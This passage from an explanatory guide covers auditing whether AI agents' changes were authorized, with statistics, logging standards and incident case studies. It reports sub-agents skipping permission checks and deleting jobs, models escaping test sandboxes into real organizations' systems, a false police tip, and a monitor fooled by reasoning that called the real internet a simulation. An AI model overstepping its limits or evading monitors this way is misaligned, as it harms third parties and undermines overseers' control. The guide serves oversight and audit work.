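However, the result covers only changes like the ones planted, and nobody can plant changes on a route they don't know about. If all 60 went through the admin web page, the test doesn't show whether the shop's records catch changes made with the old database password. If half of all real bypasses used that password and the records missed all of those, the overall detection rate would be at most 50%, despite the perfect test result.

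The tests should therefore cover as many systems and kinds of change as possible, and the shop should report the results separately. Each result will be weaker because it rests on fewer tests. If the shop splits the 60 changes evenly across six systems and detects them all, it can claim only that the detection rate for any one system is above about 74%.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing the auditor's verdicts as well. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete some fields, some entries or the whole independent record, and re-sign the shortened log. An auditor should answer "undecidable" once the necessary evidence is gone. The researchers would also count false contradictions, so an auditor couldn't do well by reporting a violation every time.

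### Estimating how many bypasses remain

To estimate how many bypasses it has missed, the shop can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology for estimating animal populations. Ecologists catch, mark and release some fish, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. The shop can do the same with two detectors by checking how many of the bypasses found by one were also found by the other.

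Suppose drift scans find 40 bypasses and log reconciliation finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The shop knows of 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 bypasses. The scans found 20 of the 30 on the reconciliation's list, or two-thirds. If that list is a fair sample of all bypasses, the scans found about two-thirds of the total, so the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

which leaves about ten that neither detector found. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the total runs from 50 to 70, so the number unseen could be anywhere from zero to 20.

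The calculation assumes that a bypass found by one detector is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose another 40 bypasses used the old database password, and neither detector can detect them. The lists don't change, so the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 100. Detectors that rely on the same log are especially likely to miss the same bypasses.

The estimate can also be too high. If the scans mostly cover firewalls and the reconciliation mostly covers payments, few bypasses will appear on both lists. An overlap of only five would give an estimate of 240. The best pair of detectors would cover the same systems but use different data.

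If neither detector finds anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so capture-recapture can't support a claim that there were no bypasses. It mainly helps the shop decide how long to keep looking after it has found some bypasses.

### The strongest wording for each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A signed log written only by the harness, with its final digest held by an outsider | "Nobody has altered these entries since the outsider received the digest." |
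| A graph in which every listed route crosses the control point | "No route on our list avoids the control point." |
| A confirmed change by an agent, with no grant in a complete grant log | "The claim that every change was authorized is false." |
| A change with no surviving grant, and a gap in the grant log | "We cannot decide whether this change was authorized, because the grant log for that hour is missing." |
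| A grant for every entry in an independent effect record | "Every recorded change was authorized." |
| The same, with evidence that the effect record is complete for the stated scope and period | "Every change in this scope and period was authorized." |
| 300 random changes from the effect record, all with valid grants | "With 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of the recorded changes were unauthorized." |
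| 60 planted changes, all detected | "With 95% confidence, we detect more than about 95% of changes like these." |
| Two detectors that find 40 and 30 bypasses, with 20 in common | "There were probably about 60 bypasses, if the detectors have no shared blind spot." |

If the shop has matched every entry in the database's own log and detected all 60 planted changes, it can write: "Every change recorded by the orders database in November had a prior grant. We detected all 60 test changes, which used the five routes we know of." Most customers would probably prefer to read that every change was authorized, but to say that, the shop would also have to show that the database log is complete.

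## Bypasses discovered only after the fact

The shop's careful statement about November could still turn out to be false if, the following summer, someone finds a change that its records missed. Some gaps are invisible while they are open, because the control and its log fail together or because the change takes effect in someone else's system. Others could be found by comparing records, but nobody does, or the search leaves out the records that matter.

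### A setting that switched off a control and its log

AI companies pay contractors to chat with their models and rate the answers. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block replies that could help somebody build a biological weapon. It disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that these classifiers had not run on any of its contractor traffic for eleven months. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with this safeguard, and ended in April 2026.

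The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the report's figures of about 50,000 people with access and around 133 million exchanges generated by them. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so reviewers were never alerted to conversations that the classifiers should have caught. A security blog post about the same report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same totals.

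These were conversations with people rather than changes made by an agent, but an agent's control point can fail in the same way. A log that records only refusals is empty both when there was nothing to refuse and when the control is off. If the log also recorded every request the control point allowed, an auditor could immediately distinguish the two cases by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of logged checks, in this case 133 million and zero.

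Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job is to try to get harmful answers out of a model. A working classifier would almost certainly have flagged some of their conversations, so somebody should have asked why there were no flags for eleven months.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and potentially dangerous uses.

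This evidence is fairly good for ordinary contractors but weaker for red-teamers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote to the report that a malicious person could probably have found work with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's transcripts would be among the 378, where a dangerous question looks like part of the job. Even with no problems found in 30 of them, up to about 34 of the 378 could have problems, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about.

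The risk report also describes an incident that did involve an agent. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents. One of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone.

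Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. Deleted jobs are easy to notice, but if the sub-agent had created an administrator account instead, the account might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The shop can reduce this risk by making sure no single setting disables both the gateway and its log. Somebody outside the team should also get an alert when either is switched off.

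### Effects in other people's systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude was supposed to attack only practice targets. By 24 July the company had found three incidents, involving six runs and dating back to April, in which Claude had gained access to the systems of real organizations.

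A sealed network should have prevented all three. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment, knew about it. As with the code freeze at Replit, telling the model about a restriction did not enforce it.

Anthropic could not have reconciled these changes against the target systems' logs, because those logs belonged to other organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach at first had not noticed anything either. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, some of which it had held for about three months.

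Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. ai.rud.is puts the sampling rate for the relevant traffic at 0.2%. If the sample was of whole runs, it had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six runs. A sample of single requests would include requests from more runs, but one request from a run lasting many hours may look harmless.

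Transcripts are also the records an auditor should trust least, because the software that runs the agent writes them. They worked here because they happened to be accurate. A log of outgoing connections kept by someone else would have been better evidence and much easier to check. In a test that should connect only to the model, every other connection is an unmatched change.

In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also wrote that nothing in the company's earlier answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His point seems fair, since Anthropic started looking because of another company's disclosure.

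#### A false tip to the police

The people affected by a much less serious action learned of it 81 days after it happened. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says this happened on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

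Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. A control point should have held these forms before the model submitted them.

The site had recorded the tip, but the police had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had sent it, and because it was labeled as spam, it didn't reach anyone who might have asked. Anthropic knew what it had asked Claude to do but did not have the police's records, so neither party could have checked the tip against Claude's instructions on its own.

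The shop can have its gateway add an identifier and a contact address to every form and message the agent sends, so that a recipient who notices something odd can more easily ask whether the shop approved it.

Anthropic has not named the other organizations that Claude's actions affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check how many there were.

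### A search that missed some of the records

Anthropic's July review covered the test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found a set that the review had missed. Those runs had also had internet access, and one contained a fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it in September and dated it to January 2026, three months before the earliest incident it had previously reported.

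The company chose what to search based on which tests it believed could reach the internet. A wrong belief of this kind had caused the incidents, so such beliefs were a poor basis for deciding where to look.

The next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the previous one. Many came from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

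That is much stronger evidence than the July review, but the search was tested on only four known incidents. By the arithmetic for planted changes, finding all four supports only a detection rate above about 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. A run whose transcript showed no sign of internet access would not have reached the second pass.

The second pass also depended on a model's judgment. In separate tests, Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning would have missed one of the incidents. Claude's reasoning in that run repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted the description. An auditor searching old records should therefore judge the agent by its actions, such as the addresses it contacted and the accounts it used, and give little weight to its explanations.

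### Certificates that nobody compared

Sometimes both records are available but nobody has compared them. The certificates that secure internet connections provide an example. A certificate ties a cryptographic key to a name or network address. A company called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the requester controls that name or address. If the authority skips the check, the certificate could help someone impersonate the real owner.

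In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The industry responded with certificate transparency, a system in which several independent parties run public logs of issued certificates. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates that mention their domains.

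Certificate transparency lets people outside the certificate authority do the reconciliation. The public log is the effect record, and the domain owner's list of requested certificates is the authorization record. A logged certificate that the owner never requested is an unmatched change. The system can't stop an authority from issuing such a certificate, but the owner can discover it without the authority's help.

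The owner has to look for unauthorized certificates, though. Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into network addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina should have checked who controlled the address. It said it had issued the certificates for internal testing.

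Fina had submitted the certificates to the public logs, but the first public report appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after it issued the first one. Cloudflare helps run the logs and even operates a service that alerts customers to certificates wrongly issued for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing its own:

- Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to a numeric address.
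- It had so many names and certificates that staff could not keep up with manual reviews, and its filters were inadequate.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare had a list of nine of the twelve certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident. Somebody could easily have made the comparison at any time in the previous year and a half. If the company had kept an exact list of the certificates it requested, a program could have filtered those out and left people with only the unexplained ones. Later that month Cloudflare added a certificate transparency dashboard to Radar, its public site for internet data.

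Cloudflare could not establish everything that had happened. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, which an impersonator would need, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates, though it would probably not have seen an interception close to a user.

Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates were logged at all. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, those programs could still have accepted them, and no comparison against the logs would have found them.

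### How long to keep records

An organization can investigate only as far back as its records go. If the shop had kept records for only 90 days, it could have looked into something like the police tip, but it would have lost the records of the January incident and about the first eight months of a gap like the one in the contractor traffic.

The shop should keep log entries for as long as the oldest gap it wants to be able to investigate, plus the time an investigation takes. Judging by these cases, eighteen months plus six would be a reasonable start. Some entries need to last longer. If Daniel approved a permission three years ago and it is still in force, an auditor needs to see the record of that grant today, so the shop should keep the record for as long as the permission exists and for the normal period after that.

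Keeping data longer reduces privacy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic intends to keep data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests that each look harmless. Thirty days may be long enough to detect those attacks, but it would have been too short for every case in this section.

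A compromise is to keep a short entry for each change for years and the full content for a few months. The short entry needs the time, account, action, target, arguments and grant identifier, plus a digest of the rest. This is enough to match changes to approvals, but it would not have been enough for the contractor review, because a model can't search a digest for dangerous questions. Whoever sets the retention limits should understand that deleting the content rules out some future searches. When an investigation opens, the shop should suspend automatic deletion, or the evidence may expire before people work out what to look for.

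### Running old records through new rules

A new kind of bypass, a newly discovered route, or an incident at another company is a good reason to search old records again. In August 2026 Anthropic ran its monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests and found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

The shop's auditor could run such a search in this order:

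1. List every system that produces relevant records, and give a written reason for each one left out.
2. Use the original logs, since a cleaned-up copy may lack the field that the new rule needs.
3. Try the new rule on known bypasses.
4. Apply a cheap, broad filter to everything, then a careful check to what remains.
5. Publish the number of records at each stage, along with the period and the systems covered.

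The first step would have helped Anthropic in July, especially if someone who had not built the tests had made the list. The last step lets outsiders judge the result. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

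The search may also flag changes that followed the rules in force at the time but break the current ones. The policy version in each grant identifies the earlier rules, so the auditor should report both whether the change was authorized under those rules and whether it would be authorized now.

### Bounding the exposed period

After finding a bypass, the shop has to work out how long the route was open. The dates of the known bypasses give only a minimum. Let f and l be the times of the first and last known bypass, g the last time before f that a test showed the control working, and r the first successful test after the repair. If the route opened once and stayed open until the repair, then

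g < opening ≤ f and l ≤ closing < r.

The shop can say that the route was open at least from f to l, and at most from g to r. When Anthropic found the January incident, f moved back by three months. Regular tests of the control narrow the range. If the shop tests its gateway every week, g can't be more than about a week before the fault began. If it has never tested the gateway, the possible period goes back to the day the gateway was installed. A history of configuration changes can narrow the period further by showing when somebody changed the faulty setting.

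The contractor gap had an unusually clear start, because the classifiers had never worked on that traffic. The Cloudflare case is even clearer, since each certificate has a recorded time of issue and of revocation. The intervals add up to far less than the 18 months for which the problem went unnoticed:

| Fina certificates for 1.1.1.1 in force | Length |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | 33 minutes |
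| 25 September to 6 November 2024 | 42 days |
| 5 March 2025 | 1 minute |
| 24 May to 4 September 2025 | 102 days |

At least one unrevoked certificate existed for about 144 days in total. The exposure may have lasted slightly longer, because revoking a certificate doesn't take effect on every device immediately.

### Notifying the people affected

Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. One was hard to reach, and the company was still trying when it published its account on 30 July. By September it had notified everyone affected by the four incidents.

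Cloudflare's experience shows that the recipient can also lose a notice. Two people reported the certificates through its security reporting program on 2 and 3 September, and staff misclassified both reports. The company responded only after somebody wrote to a public mailing list, about 30 hours after the first private report. Three of the certificates were still valid on the day *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) gave another public notice. Anyone who sends a notice should ask for confirmation that a person has read it, and try another channel if none arrives.

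A useful notice gives the exact times with a time zone, the account or network address that made the change, and what it did, so the recipient can search its own records. The Philadelphia police found the false tip once they knew about it. The recipient may also find changes missing from the sender's records, so the shop should ask what the recipient found and include it in its own reconciliation.

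The notice should go out before the investigation is complete and include only what the records establish. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, partly because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The dates and affected systems were more useful to the organizations concerned, and Anthropic did not have to retract them.

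### Why later approval doesn't repair the gap

Suppose the auditor discovers in December that a €300 refund made in March bypassed the gateway. Maria looks at the order and confirms that the customer deserved the money, so the shop doesn't need to recover it. But the gateway had no way to block the refund, and a refund to a thief could have gone through the same way. Maria also can't review refunds that nobody has found.

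Anthropic likewise found no clear misuse when it reviewed its contractor traffic, and considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. Even so, the company retroactively raised the risk assessment in its February 2026 report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported.

The shop should do the same with its own claims. It can record Maria's verdict as a separate entry dated December, but the refund stays on March's list of unmatched changes. If the shop has told customers that it authorized every change in March, it has to withdraw that statement, even if every refund was deserved.

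## How auditors and regulators test the claim

The shop found the March refund itself, but customers and regulators who rely on its claim that every change its AI agent made was authorized will want an outsider to test it. Financial auditors have long done the same for claims about sales and payments. What the test can find depends mostly on which record the auditor starts from.

### The two directions of a test

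*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that ISA 315, an international auditing standard, separates two ways a company's books can be wrong. They can include events that never happened, which is a failure of occurrence, or leave out events that did, which is a failure of completeness. An auditor tests completeness by starting from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and looking for each item in the books.

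Suppose the shop records its approvals as tickets. The ticket system holds 400 approved changes for November, and the agent made each of them once, but the database log shows 403 changes. The agent made the other three with the old password and without tickets.

An auditor who picks 50 tickets and looks up each one in the database log is testing whether the shop carried out its approvals as given. This could reveal a refund of €400 where Daniel had approved €40. It can't reveal any of the three extra changes, even if the auditor checks all 400 tickets, because those changes aren't on the list of tickets.

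An auditor can test for unapproved changes only by starting from the changes and looking for a ticket for each. If the auditor samples 50 of the 403 changes, the sample has about a 33% chance of including at least one of the three that have no ticket. Checking all 403 would find all three.

An auditor can easily run the wrong test by accident. If the auditor asks for a list of November's changes and a manager exports it from the ticket system, the file will list tickets, even if it is called "changes", and will leave out any change made without a ticket.

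AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The shop's auditor could watch an administrator run the query on the database log, then read the query's filters and compare the number of results with the log's sequence numbers. Even a sensible-looking filter, such as one that leaves out retired accounts, might remove every change made with the old password.

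The auditor should also ask about access to evidence early. Before accepting work under ISAE 3000, another international standard, a practitioner considers whether they can obtain the necessary evidence. If the shop can't hand over the database log, the auditor should learn that before agreeing to give an opinion on whether every change was authorized.

### Rules that already require a comparison

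Some industries have required this kind of comparison since long before AI agents existed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the power grid, including CIP-010 on configuration changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for federal systems. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for organizations that handle card data, so it probably applies to the shop.

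| Rule | What the organization must do | How often | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010-4, requirement R2 | Monitor for changes to the baseline, then document and investigate unauthorized ones | At least every 35 days | How to monitor and how deeply to investigate |
| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-3(7) | Review system changes to determine whether any were unauthorized | At an interval it chooses, or after events it names | Which changes to control, and usually whether to adopt this control at all |
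| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirement 11.5.2 | Compare critical files and alert staff to unauthorized modifications | At least weekly | Which files are critical |

NERC's standard comes closest to full reconciliation. It requires a baseline that lists each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorize and document any change that departs from the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days of completing the change. It can therefore compare the running system with both the approved baseline and the record of approvals.

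The 35-day check covers only high-impact systems, such as those at major control centers, and only what is in the baseline. The baseline doesn't include user accounts, so the check wouldn't detect an agent that gave itself administrator rights. A company that only took a snapshot every 35 days would have about a 3% chance of seeing a port that somebody opened for one day.

NIST leaves much more to the organization's discretion. The main control, CM-3, requires an organization to decide which kinds of change need approval, review each proposed change, document the decision and keep the records for a period it chooses. The explicit requirement to search for unauthorized changes is in an enhancement, CM-3(7), which isn't in any of NIST's standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an agency can follow the high baseline without adopting it. Another control, SI-7, requires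 tools that detect unauthorized changes, but the organization chooses which software and information they check.

PCI DSS sets a mandatory interval for change-detection checks, but someone must still compare each alert with the change approvals that the standard requires elsewhere. A separate rule requires organizations to check payment pages for tampering weekly or at an interval they justify with a risk analysis.

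These rules cover computer configuration, so none of them would require the shop to reconcile its refunds or emails. Their intervals also suit people better than agents, which can make thousands of changes in a week. The shop can still apply NERC's combination of a fixed maximum interval and a duty to investigate to its payments, with a much shorter interval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the rule people most often cite for agent logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The Act explains what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release, but for most systems it doesn't list what they must contain.

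The EU AI Act lists what must be logged for only one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must log, among other things, the start and end of each use and who verified the results. The Act has no such list for an agent that pays invoices or deletes files.

Article 12 also doesn't specify who must write the log. A company could comply with a log written only by the agent's own harness, but such a log can't settle a claim like the one about external emails. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore rejects the argument that Article 12 logging is enough. The criticism is fair, although the legislators had a wider purpose than settling claims about authorization.

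The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The Annex III date was previously 2 August 2026, and some documents still give it, including the August draft of Sharif's log format. The draft also cites Article 12 as requiring logs to conform to recognized standards, but that requirement was in the Commission's 2021 proposal and not in the Act as adopted.

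The shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so these duties may not apply to it. Where they do apply, companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months wouldn't have been long enough to investigate the start of the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic.

### The state of the logging standards

Standards could fill in what the Act leaves out, but most are still drafts. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026. The European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was under approval at the end of September. Zhao and colleagues found that current guidance doesn't specify which records would show whether a claim is true, but they couldn't read either of these texts, so their finding may not hold for them.

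The two IETF drafts on audit records are individual proposals, which anyone may submit, whereas the agent authorization draft is a working-group document. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless renewed, and Sharif's runs until February 2027. Neither creates any duty, and both are still unfinished, even if a vendor advertises compliance with one of them.

The August version of Sharif's draft adds a useful rule that each log entry must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action, because a log written afterward can't show that a check took place beforehand. For high-risk systems, an entry with the authorization decision must precede any action that changes something outside the agent. The recorder supplies the timing label itself, so an auditor would want an outside timestamp, which the draft leaves optional. If an entry doesn't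 name the component that wrote it, readers must assume that the agent did.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz, by contrast, propose a design meant to work without anyone having to trust the agent. The user's software, the agent and each outside service write their own records, and a separate auditing service signs them and registers important ones in an append-only public or shared log. The design also records every change in the agent's permissions, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given moment. It doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator who controls every role.

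*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a simpler addition to this guidance. For every class of consequential change, an organization should name a writer other than the agent to record the changes, and routinely reconcile that record with the agent's. If regulators added only one requirement, this would probably be the most useful, because an auditor could check it on the first day.

### Who should hold the independent record

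Parties outside the shop already keep records of many changes. The bank records every refund, and the cloud provider records every call to its API. These parties have their own reasons to be accurate, and the shop can't edit what they record. But their records may leave out details the shop needs. A bank statement shows that €40 went to a customer, but not which grant identifier the agent used.

For emails and database changes, the shop could give the record to a team that doesn't run the agents. This is cheap and protects against the agent and the people responsible for it, but it doesn't protect a customer against the shop's directors, who can give orders to both teams. An outside company could hold the entire record, but the shop would have to hand over a lot of personal data. A reasonable compromise is for the internal team to keep the record and send regular digests to an outsider, with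 test changes to check that the record is complete.

The auditor should be able to query the record without going through the team under audit, whoever holds it. Otherwise, that team chooses what the auditor sees. A business buying an agent service should ask the vendor who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. If the vendor says the logs are tamper-proof, the buyer should ask which record the agent doesn't write.

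### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Several agreements made in autumn 2026 show how much an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluator may inspect. They concern the alignment and monitoring of AI models more than the authorization of individual changes, but the evaluators face the same problem as the shop's auditor, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring doesn't cover all of its agents' activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. Only the unredacted version gives the details of these weaknesses, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, since a future model could learn from a public list of weaknesses, but without the details the public can't judge how serious they are.

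In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

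This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could read what the company had written about its gaps but lacked the access to look for others. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

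METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. That is a good rule for any audit with secret evidence, because readers can then learn how much the findings depend on evidence they can't check.

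OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organizations, each assessing its own subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the claims the team will assess is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. The team can support this claim only if the records would have shown any attempt, just as an auditor can support the claim that every change was authorized only if the records would have shown any unauthorized change.

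Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

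The rule on conversations has some merit, since a casual remark is weak evidence and financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. But it could make bypasses much harder to find, because the person who knows about the old password is usually an engineer, and the password may not be in any document. An auditor should use the conversation as a lead and look for the account in the database.

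Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

Wider access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges's most serious objection seems to be that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

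An auditor's independence matters most when the evidence is secret, because everyone else has to rely on the judgment of the few people who can see the records. If anyone could rerun the reconciliation, the auditor's friendships with the people being audited would hardly matter.

### Cost, privacy and false alarms

The small delays measured by Dai and colleagues suggest that computers can keep and compare the records quickly. Investigating unmatched changes takes longer because people have to do it. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 changes a week and 1% of them go unmatched for innocent reasons, such as late log entries. At 15 minutes each, those 100 items take 25 hours a week. If there is one real bypass a month, staff will review more than 400 false alarms for every bypass they find, and may well start closing items without reading them.

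Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much with that. If the shop makes every system log the grant identifier and the share falls to 0.1%, the same work takes two and a half hours. A filter can also reduce the amount to review. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline automatically removes likely false positives and passes about 50 agent transcripts a week to researchers. But a filter can discard a real problem, so somebody should regularly read a random sample of what it removed.

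The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because an independent record is another copy of what people did. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that agent records can contain users' prompts, confidential business information and the data that tools return. An identifier that follows a task from one service to the next helps an auditor, but it also lets those services track the user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it.

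They also suggest registering only a digest of sensitive content and keeping the content elsewhere. The entry still reveals that something happened at a particular time. If there are few possible values, the content can also be guessed from the digest. For example, anybody can compute the digest of every refund amount up to €1,000, to the cent, and see which one matches. Combining the amount with a secret random value before computing the digest prevents this, but the auditor must be able to obtain that value later to check the digest.

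If the organization hides too much, the auditor can't test the claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the independent record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. To do that, the organization has to decide exactly what it is claiming before it designs the log.

The shop also doesn't need the same evidence for every change. A detailed independent record is probably justified for payments, deletions and permission changes, where one bypass can do lasting harm. For product descriptions and stock levels, which staff can easily correct, a nightly comparison of two copies may be enough. The shop should then leave those changes out of its claim about authorization, or state that it has weaker evidence for them.
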